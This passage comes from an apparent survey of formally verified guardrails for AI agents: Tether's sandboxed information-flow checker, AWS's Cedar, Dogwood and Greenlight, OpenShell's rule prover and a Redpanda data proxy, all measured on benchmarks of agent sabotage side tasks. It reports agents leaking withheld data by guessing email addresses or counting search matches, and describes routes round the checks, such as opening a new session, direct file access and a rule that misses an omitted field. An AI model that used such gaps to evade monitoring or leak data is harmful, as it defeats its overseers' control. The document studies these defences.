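SEVerA's guarantee covers agents written in Dafny, in which every call to a model has a contract. Most coding agents instead type commands into a Linux terminal, and a command can start any program on the machine, including a script the agent has just written. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other institutions, put a verified rule checker around such an agent. They proved theorems about the rules but have only tested the software that gives the checker a description of what each command does.

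### Running a command before deciding on it

The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. A line that starts a script might tidy up some files, or it might send them to a stranger. Tether therefore runs each command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. The command runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment. The program can read the machine's files, but any change it makes goes into a disposable layer on top of them.
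2. A tracer records the program's *system calls*, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to another computer.
3. A translator called Isolate turns this record into a short list of abstract actions, such as copying one file to another or uploading a file to an address. There are 11 kinds.
4. A checker written in Lean compares each action with the rule set and allows or denies it.
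5. If the checker allows everything, Tether keeps the changes. Otherwise it throws them away.

A local proxy holds each network request until the checker decides whether to allow it, because a request can't be recalled once it has left the machine.

The F-16's filter also predicts the flight path before it allows a command, but it has to use a simplified model of the jet. Tether runs the real program on a copy of the real files, so it needs no model of the program. But its tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

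### Labels and joins

In the paper's running example, an agent uploads a report to GitHub. It then overwrites the report with a sensitive list of servers and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a checker that considers each request separately, as the commercial tools Cedar and OpenShell do, must allow both or deny both.

Tether can tell them apart because it attaches a *label* to every file. A label has two parts. Confidentiality has four levels, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. The agent's *context*, meaning everything the language model has seen so far, has a label too. Labels then spread with the data:

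| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file into the context | The context's label rises to cover the file's |
| Create a file | Its contents get the context's label |
| Copy a file | The copy gets the original's label |
| Combine several files | The result gets a label that covers all of them |
| Upload a file | None, but the checker looks at the labels first |

The label that covers several others is their *join*, written ⊔. It is the lowest label that is at least as high as each of them in both parts. If a program combines the server list with an untrusted public file, the result is both sensitive and untrusted:

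$$(\text{Sensitive}, \text{Trusted}) \sqcup (\text{Public}, \text{Untrusted}) = (\text{Sensitive}, \text{Untrusted})$$

In the example, one rule permits an upload to GitHub only if

$$\text{confidentiality}(\text{context} \sqcup \text{file}) \le \text{Public}$$

The whole sequence then goes like this:

| Step | Context | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public | Allow |
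| Copy the server list over the report | Public | Sensitive from now on | Allow |
| Upload the report | Public | Sensitive | Deny |
| Upload a status file copied from a public template | Public | Sensitive | Allow |

The copy command prints nothing, so the server list never enters the language model's context, which stays Public throughout. If the agent had printed the list, its context would have become Sensitive, and the same rule would have blocked every later upload to GitHub, including the harmless status file.

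The method dates to 1976, when Denning worked out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* what structure such labels must have. The argument for joins is that a program permitted to send *a* + *b* somewhere could run with *b* set to zero. It would then be sending *a*, so it also needs permission to send *a*, and likewise *b*. Denning also showed that if every step is secure, any sequence of steps is secure, so a checker can control what happens over a long run by examining one action at a time.

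Nobody can reliably trace which inputs affected a language model's output, as engineers often can with ordinary programs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that for now the only safe assumption is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Tether's single label for the whole context follows from this assumption.

Labels also keep the rule set short. A checker that has only a log of past actions, such as Amazon's Dogwood, needs a separate pattern for each route that data might take. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to five copies, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 patterns. In Tether, the label travels with the data, so a single rule at the upload is enough.

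### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues proved theorems about the rule language that hold for any rule set and any system of labels. If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules can't override the denial. If one rule set requires another, nothing can bypass the required one. The order of the rules makes no difference. When the checker denies an action, no labels change.

These theorems would also hold for a foolish rule set. The more interesting proofs concern the 24 rules that the team used in its experiments. They establish seven *invariants*, properties that stay true however long the agent runs:

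- Data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges.
- An agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't change the excepted files either, unless they are caches.
- Secret data stays on local addresses, and sensitive data goes only there or to the application's own services, such as its database.
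- No data goes to an address on the blocklist.
- If a task comes with a list of permitted addresses, the agent contacts only those, local addresses and the application's services.

The proofs work by induction on the number of actions. For the first invariant, suppose the context starts at Sensitive or lower. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise its label, and the rules allow these actions only when the incoming data is Sensitive or lower. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so the context is still Sensitive or lower after the action. If the checker denies the action, nothing changes. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so the invariant holds after any number of them.

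The first invariant covers the data as well as the labels. Data labelled Secret at the start never reaches the context by any route that the abstract actions describe, even if its label is later changed or lost. An invariant about labels alone would be of little use, because a system that lost a file's label whenever someone copied the file could still satisfy it.

A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. If a property is false, the model can search for a sequence of allowed actions that breaks it. This helps people who write rules, because twenty-four rules with long lists of exceptions are hard to check by eye, while each invariant takes a line or two to state.

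The invariants depend on somebody labelling the right files. The default label is Public and Trusted, so if a file holds a password and no labelling rule matches its name, the theorem about secret data doesn't apply to it. The team also adjusted the labels and lists of exceptions for each task, using the task's description.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero, so *b* then reveals something about *a*. Labelling the whole context catches much of this, because whatever the agent writes after reading a file carries that file's label. But Sistla and colleagues say a monitor that watches one run at a time can't rule out such flows precisely, because that requires comparing what would have happened in different runs.

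### The tested translation

All seven invariants are about sequences of abstract actions. They apply to a real computer only if Isolate translates system calls correctly. If it missed a copy, a sensitive file would keep a Public label, and the checker would correctly apply its rules to the wrong facts. In the inequality for combining proof and testing, with *V* as a violation of an invariant,

$$P(V) \le P(\text{Isolate mistranslates}) + 0$$

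as long as the rest of the trusted base works, which includes the Linux kernel, the sandbox, the tracer and the network proxy.

Proving the translation correct would be hard because Linux offers many ways to do the same thing. A program can copy a file with the standard copy command, through a chain of other commands, or by having the kernel copy the data directly. The team fuzzed Isolate instead. Each test begins with a random plan, such as copying file A to B and then adding B to the end of C. The Lean checker processes the plan as written, which gives the correct decision and labels. The fuzzer also turns the plan into a real script, picking a random method for each step, and Isolate runs and translates the script. If the decisions or the final labels differ, the translation has a bug. The team also had an AI agent try to defeat the whole system, and fixed the faults it exposed until none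 of its attempts succeeded.

This testing is much better than a fixed list of cases because a verified program supplies the correct answer, but it covers only the methods that the fuzzer's developers knew to include.

Other verified checkers for agents have the same boundary. *Agenra* (2026) has a core verified in Lean, but its proofs don't cover the tools' descriptions, the software that runs the tools or any hidden effects they have. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its checker admits a tool call only if the call satisfies the rules. The proof assumes that an adapter reports the state of the environment faithfully and that every call with consequences goes through the checker. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't tell what they will do. Blocking them is safe but would make a coding agent nearly useless, which is the problem Isolate is meant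 to solve.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by applying a formal monitor to recorded agent runs. Its main finding is that the monitor's usefulness depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. In each run, an AI agent does a system-administration or software task. In the attack runs, it also pursues a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest has four different side tasks and LinuxArena has 81. The team rebuilt each environment and replayed the agent's commands one at a time.

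The team left out runs that needed outside services it couldn't imitate and runs it couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, it kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, Isolate could capture it, and Tether had a model of its effects. These *in-scope* runs consist of 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs.

For comparison, the team tested Claude Code's Auto Mode on the same runs. This monitor uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to judge each command. The team tested it once with its default instructions and once with Tether's rules and labels added.

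| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the rules | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the rules | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |
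| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Giving the language model the rules made it block fewer harmless runs, but it missed more attacks because it applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently. It could also reach different verdicts on the same run. A program that evaluates the rules exactly doesn't have these problems.

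The results differed greatly between the two benchmarks. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the rules missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it did far worse on both counts. LinuxArena supplied 86% of the harmless runs, so it largely determines the overall false-positive rates of 4.7% for Tether and 3.5% for Auto Mode with the rules. If the two benchmarks counted equally, Tether would have the lower rate, at 3.7% compared with 8.2%.

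A perfect score on 344 attacks is impressive, but it is weak evidence about attacks in general. The attacks aren't independent samples of those a deployed monitor will face, since 199 of them pursue the same four goals and a real attacker can choose others. The 3/*n* rule, which would otherwise put the miss rate below about 0.9%, therefore doesn't apply. The selection of attacks is an even bigger limitation. An attack counts as in scope only if Tether can observe its actions and has a model for them, so the experiment tests only whether the rules and the translation work where they are supposed to.

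The team also refined its rules by testing successive versions on benchmark runs, with a language model proposing changes, until the rules satisfied all seven invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. The team didn't use the side tasks when setting the labels and exceptions for each task. Still, the rules may fit these benchmarks better than a company's own servers. Good security rules normally take a long time to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical rule sets for SELinux, a security system built into Linux, took about five years of work.

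The harmless runs in MonitoringBenchHonest may also contain less suspicious behaviour than real ones. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026), in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, screened the 550 harmless runs they generated and replaced 12 that looked suspicious. In most of the 12, the agent had mishandled a secret key without being asked to do anything harmful, and Tether's rules are likely to block that sort of behaviour.

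### Blocks on harmless runs

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, often while installing a package. Another seven contacted undeclared addresses. Sistla and colleagues consider these blocks correct, and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases instead of refusing.

The remaining 17 are real mistakes. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones. Tether detects only that the program read the files, so it has to treat their contents as possibly having reached the agent. Finer tracking inside the search program could avoid this, but system calls alone don't show which contents the program passed on.

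These cases are a mild form of *label creep*. Nothing in Tether lowers the context's label, so an agent that has read a sensitive file stays restricted for the rest of the run. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem in groups of agents that share a task. The simulated agents keep everything they have seen and pass labels on with every message. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that a cautious rule set might block because they carry or introduce a high label.

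The layout of the group made a noticeable difference. With five agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive ones, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication, because the central agent collected labels and spread them. Across nine layouts, the proportion of possible links present had a correlation of −0.96 with the loss. Adding agents also helped, because each one saw less. But linking every pair directly takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also limited the spread.

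No layout stopped it completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to lower a label, for instance after removing the names from a medical report. Tether's designers left this out because their rules didn't need it, and say it would be easy to add. Adding the action may be easy, but somebody then has to decide when lowering a label is safe. If a language model makes that decision, the guarantee depends on the model again. (The simulation involved no language models, and it counts labelled calls, not failed tasks, so the actual cost to users could be smaller.)

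### Attacks visible only in content

An agent with permission to edit a program can fix a bug in it or add a harmful line. Both edits are the same abstract action on the same file with the same labels. No rule about labels or addresses can distinguish them, so somebody has to read the code.

Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need this kind of judgement, and that no formal monitor can handle them. These are not percentages of the whole benchmarks. The paper gives them while discussing the "remaining" runs that the team could replay, which most naturally means those outside the in-scope set.

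The arithmetic supports this reading. According to the paper, stricter rules would let Tether intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest. Together with the 28.2%, that leaves 35.5% for everything else. But the 417 in-scope runs are already 38% of the 1,100 runs that Kucukkurt and Elasky released, and they must be an even larger share of those the team could replay. So if both percentages have the same base, it can't include the in-scope runs. That leaves at most 683 of the released runs, and 28.2% of 683 is 193, so content matters in at most about 18% of the benchmark. The percentages also mix attacks with harmless runs, so they don't show how many attacks would get through.

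The stricter rules forbid all background processes and database connections, because Tether doesn't yet model what happens inside them. With these rules, Tether could intercept another 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs, meaning only that it would block the run or ask the user. Many ordinary software tasks need a database, so a developer would probably find these rules very annoying.

LeanGuard has a similar gap. It checks what an agent does with its tools, but not what it writes to the user. In tests on customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% of the time with it.

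Sistla and colleagues propose adding a trained classifier that reads the content and reports what it finds to the checker as another abstract action. The theorems would then hold provided the classifier is right, which would be supported by tests, as it is for chatbot guardrail classifiers. A simpler option is to run a language-model monitor alongside Tether and block whatever either rejects. Together, Tether and Auto Mode with the rules would have blocked at most 4.7% + 3.5% = 8.2% of the harmless in-scope runs.

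### When attacks are rare

More than a sixth of the runs in the Tether experiment were attacks. For a company whose developers use a coding agent all day, the share should be very much smaller. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and that Tether performs as it did in the experiment. The chance that a blocked run is really an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.047} \approx 0.002$$

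or about 0.2%. In other words, 10,000 runs would include one attack, which Tether would block, along with about 465 harmless runs. If a person spent two minutes on each block, finding that one attack would take more than 15 hours.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked per 10,000 runs | Harmless runs blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 1.00 | 465 | 0.21% |
| Auto Mode | 0.92 | 975 | 0.09% |
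| Auto Mode with the rules | 0.89 | 346 | 0.26% |

The perfect detection rate makes almost no difference to the last column. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this point about computer security in 2000. When nearly everything is harmless, the false-positive rate determines how likely an alarm is to be real. Axelsson expected that people who mostly see false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

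At this attack rate, Auto Mode with the rules would miss about one attack in every 93,000 runs. Tether would block that attack, but over those runs it would also block about 1,100 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the attack would do. It probably is if the attack would steal a customer database.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, some 465 times lower than Tether's, for half of all blocks to be real attacks. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 harmless runs without a single block. If only the 17 clear mistakes counted as false positives, real attacks would make up a somewhat larger share of blocks, but still less than 1%. If attacks were more common, at one in 100 runs, about 18% of Tether's blocks would be real attacks.

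A person doesn't have to review every block, however, because Tether can discard the changes and let the agent try something else. A harmless agent may then find a permitted way to finish. Sankar and colleagues found that when LeanGuard named the broken rule, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% when it reported only that the call hadn't run. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated the same mistake less often.

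## Commercial rule enforcement for agents and the translation from plain language

Most companies would find it hard to write and check rules as thoroughly as Tether's designers did. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now offers Greenlight, a service that drafts rules from a company's documents, checks them with a solver and enforces them on the company's agents.

### From Cedar to Greenlight

AWS's rule checkers are built on Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon released in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids some kind of request. The engine denies a request if no rule permits it, or if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a solver can analyse its rules fairly easily.

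Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved, among other things, that a request is always denied if a "forbid" rule matches it. The engine that customers run is a separate program, written in Rust. The developers test it by giving the model and the engine the same random requests and comparing their decisions. The proofs therefore apply to the running code only to the extent that testing shows it matches the model, much as Tether's do.

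In December 2025 AWS began applying Cedar to agents on AgentCore, its platform for running them. The feature left preview in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and the engine checks each call that passes through. AWS's David Richardson gave VentureBeat the example of a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 and must hand larger cases to a person. The engine does not use the agent's reasoning, so a malicious instruction that misleads the agent does not affect the limit.

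InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions about what the agent has already done, such as passing an identity check in the last 15 minutes. The history covers one session and at most 24 hours, and an engine can hold 25 such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* also warns that the caller supplies the session's ID, so a new session restarts every count. An agent limited to three refunds an hour can therefore issue three more as soon as its software opens another session.

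A gateway can't control an agent that runs commands on a developer's laptop. AWS released Strands Box for this case in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that the operating system confines the agent, and that shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic go through four checkpoints with a shared history. A rule can then block network requests once the agent has read customer data, whichever program read it. But when the user gives the agent direct access to files, reading them bypasses the checkpoints. If those files contain the customer data, the history doesn't record the read and the rule doesn't take effect. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that Strands Box has more code in its trusted base than some alternatives, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the rules.

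Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, adds help with writing the rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the steps:

1. The company selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
2. A solver looks for conflicting rules and for ways to reach resources that the agent should not have.
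3. People look at which scenarios and recorded calls the draft would block, and approve or reject it.
4. An engine in AgentCore or Strands Box, outside the agent, blocks calls that break an approved rule.
5. Greenlight later proposes changes based on the agent's recent activity, and people review those too.

### What a solver can find

Some mistakes in a rule can be detected without knowing what the company wanted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule permits nothing; its author meant "or". Another rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is every order. The solver turns each rule into a formula and checks whether any request satisfies it, or whether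 any request fails to satisfy it.

The same technique can compare two rule sets. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has a rule prover built on the solver Z3. If OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change to the rules. A person gives final approval and needs to know what else the change would allow.

Suppose an agent may only read from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and wants permission to report a bug there. Reading uses the method GET and reporting uses POST. For a request with method *m* and path *p*, the old and proposed rules are

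$$\text{Old}: \; m = \text{GET}$$

$$\text{New}: \; m = \text{GET} \;\text{ or }\; (m = \text{POST} \text{ and } p \text{ starts with /repos/acme/site/})$$

The question is whether any request satisfies New but not Old:

$$\text{New}(m, p) \;\text{ and not }\; \text{Old}(m, p)$$

This is true exactly when *m* is POST and *p* starts with /repos/acme/site/. Z3 would return an example, perhaps a POST to /repos/acme/site/merges, which merges one branch of the code into another. The agent didn't need permission to do that. The reviewer can narrow the new permission to the one path for reporting bugs, then ask whether the new rules permit any request other than those to that path and those the old rules already permitted. If Z3 proves that no such request exists, the change adds no other permissions.

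The answer depends on how much of the system the prover models. The developer zredlined writes in *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap* that the first version covers the permissions attached to GitHub credentials, routes for leaking data and ways around write restrictions, and that connectors such as Slack will come later. A prototype of the comparison rightly gives no answer when the rules use features it can't model yet.

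Comparisons are useful because people misjudge changes. In an example from AWS, a store gives bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "limited editions, when the order exceeds 200". Adding a condition looks stricter. But the solver's query reduces to

$$\text{limited edition} \;\text{ and }\; 50 \le \text{quantity} \le 200$$

so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's tool reports the new rules as more permissive. It can't tell whether the store wanted that.

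### A thousand steps

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for Greenlight with a calculation about compounding errors. ITWeb quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops gives about a 35% success rate. The exact figure is slightly higher:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 36.8\%$$

This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the run. Agents often notice and correct their mistakes, so fewer runs may fail than this implies. Long runs still need a very low rate of uncorrected errors.

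How much can rules help? Let *s* be the share of errors that break a written rule, and suppose the engine blocks all of those. The chance of a run with no other error is

$$\bigl(1 - 0.001\,(1-s)\bigr)^{1000} \approx e^{-(1-s)}$$

This is about 61% if half of the errors break a rule, and about 90% if 90% do. Reaching 99% requires rules that catch 99% of all errors. Even then, blocking a call does not complete the task.

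For an agent that handles refunds, the share depends on what goes wrong:

| Error | Can a rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Refunding $5,000 when the limit is $500 | Yes, because the amount is in the call |
| Refunding without a supervisor's approval | Yes, if approvals are in the session's history |
| Refunding $80 to someone who isn't entitled to it | Only if some field in the call or history shows this |
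| Giving a customer the wrong refund terms | No, if the agent just writes a reply |
| Failing to refund someone who is owed money | No, because the engine can only block calls |

A field in the agent's call may be wrong. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it takes the order date from the call. If the agent enters a recent date by mistake, the rule allows the refund, and only a refund tool that looks up the date itself would catch the error. AWS distinguishes such inputs from facts like the customer's tier, which come from a login token that the model can't alter.

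Errors of omission are harder still. AWS vice president Shawn Bice, quoted in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, gives "never leave a passenger stranded" as an example of what should be a rule rather than an instruction. An engine can prevent an agent from cancelling a seat before it has booked another. But if the airline cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded even though no call broke a rule.

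### From a sentence to a rule

Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That is reasonable once a rule is in formal language, apart from bugs in the engine. Misinterpretation is more likely earlier, when a language model turns the company's sentence into a rule. AWS's own guide to this step, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, is much more careful, and explains that validation can show that a rule is well formed and refers to real tools, but not that it expresses what its author meant.

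Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". For example, "allow a refund if the customer is a gold member or has a receipt and the amount is under $100" could mean that gold members can get a refund of any size, or that the $100 limit applies to everyone. Both readings give valid rules with no contradictions, so the solver won't flag either one.

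AWS's worked translations show how much such choices can matter. A bank wants to block a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The translation counts every attempted transfer, including blocked ones, which AWS calls the safer reading. If the agent requests $60,000 by mistake, the engine blocks the transfer but still counts it, so every other transfer in that session is blocked for the next 12 hours, even one of $10.

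Another of the bank's sentences prohibits transfers unless the caller has passed an identity check in the last 15 minutes. AWS's translation is a rule that *permits* transfers after such a check. This works only while no other rule permits transfers. If the bank later adds a rule allowing customers to move up to $100 between their own accounts, those small transfers will no longer need the identity check. Writing the requirement as a "forbid" rule would have avoided this. A comparison of the old and new rule sets would show that the new one is more permissive, but the bank intended that, so a reviewer could easily approve the change.

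AWS's translator also sets aside sentences that it can't turn into enforceable rules. One example is acting in the customer's best financial interest, which isn't a condition on any action. Another is redacting a social security number, because the engine can deny a call but not edit it. Dogwood can't express "no wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays" because it has no calendar. Companies have to cover these requirements some other way.

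Garman's arithmetic also applies to translation. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. If a language model had a 99.9% chance of translating each policy correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of 1,000 policies right would again be about 37%. Translation's big advantage is that people can review a rule once and then use it for millions of calls, but if they miss a mistake, the engine will enforce the wrong rule every time.

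### Plans and measurements

AWS says that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", according to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*. Bice describes it more narrowly, saying that the proof holds only for the rules and the system the organisation has specified and modelled, and that there is no miracle solution for AI safety.

Many companies are interested in Greenlight, but so far their use of it is only planned. Delta Air Lines intends to use it to check that its agents follow airline rules, and Salesforce and ServiceNow intend to build it into their own products. UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, summarising a Fortune report, describes several of the companies as considering it. The launch reports include no figures on how often Greenlight drafts a wrong rule or blocks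 harmless work. The closest measurements come from two studies of similar systems.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested automatic translation into Cedar. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a rule document. Cedar's tools checked the drafts for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second language model judged whether they matched the text. The rule document contained 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had generated the document with GPT-5.2 and a hazard analysis, and had turned 23 of its rules into code by hand.

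Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the generated rules. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked 253 of 259 ordinary runs (98%) and all 99 adversarial runs. The researchers present high block rates as a sign of broad coverage, but a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked every one of these runs. Two of the most active rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any change, and the recorded runs probably had no user available to confirm. The blocks may therefore be correct under the written rules, but if a hospital installed those rules on these agents, the agents could hardly ever update a record.

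The rules also interfered with reading. In the two set-ups where agents had purpose-built tools, they blocked 176 of 430 ordinary runs that changed nothing, although Mondl and colleagues say that the rules can't block a run without a write. They didn't measure usefulness, but they warn that developers tend to switch the protection off when rules are too strict.

One of the published rules shows how a translation can go wrong unnoticed. It is described as forbidding clinical data lookups without a patient's ID, but it only blocks calls whose arguments contain the exact text `"patient_id":null`. A call that left the field out, or put an empty string in it, would get past this rule. Cedar's checks can't detect the problem because the rule is valid and does block some calls.

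Four of the document's eight sections, on matters such as clinical reasoning and refusing misuse, never became rules because they would have needed a classifier to judge the agent's words. Some of the rules that did the blocking came from existing program code, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed, rather than from plain language. The results don't include the share of the 88 rules that the system translated correctly, the number a prospective customer would most want.

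### When the rules are fixed in advance

Enforcement looks much stronger when translation isn't part of the test. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the data company Redpanda put a proxy between agents and imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. They fixed the rules before the experiment. The proxy uses Cedar to allow or block each call, and it can also narrow a query, remove fields from the answer or mask parts of the text. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the researchers prove that rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. The proof relies on assumptions such as every call passing through the proxy, and the researchers test whether the code behaves like the model used in the proof.

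They ran 3,621 trials with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the main comparison, all the agents had six data-handling rules in their prompts, and half of the trials also used the proxy:

| Outcome | Rules in the prompt only | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
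| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work without a failure or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With each family of similar tasks weighted equally, the proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). A bug in the imitation systems affected 116 trials, but excluding those trials barely changed the result.

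The drop in completed tasks is partly intended. Of the 71 tasks, 12 required an action the rules were supposed to deny or hold for approval, and no agent with the proxy completed those. On the five tasks that needed no intervention, agents succeeded 90% of the time, but five tasks are too few to show how much the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

In a second experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.7% of trials were free of security failures when the proxy could only block calls, narrow queries and filter out whole records. Letting the proxy also remove fields, mask values and restrict what agents could write raised this to 100%. AWS's engine can permit or deny a call but can't edit it, so a company that wants agents to read a record without its sensitive fields needs another tool.

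Even the full proxy didn't prevent every leak. In four trials, including two outside the main comparison, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the proxy had withheld, which the agent had worked out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent used permitted searches to look for different strings in a hidden email field and reported how many records matched each one, which revealed part of the field's contents. Millstone and colleagues suggest returning less precise counts or limiting repeated queries, but they haven't tested either.

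## The proposal to guarantee the safety of general AI systems

The guarantees described so far each cover something narrow, such as one aircraft or one set of rules. Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems that can act in almost any field and may become more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out this proposal. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. A *guaranteed safe* system, as they define it, needs three things:

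- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't

The result might be that an AI controller has at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a blackout, provided that the world model is right. A proof about a neural network alone relates its inputs to its outputs. Blackouts and injuries happen outside the network, so a proof about them has to include a model of the world.

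Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of testing, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair, but bridge engineers worked with steel and gravity, which are much easier to model than people.

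### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI that generates cause-and-effect models, checked against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
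| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit | Fuzzing that also uses the AI's internal states |
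| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

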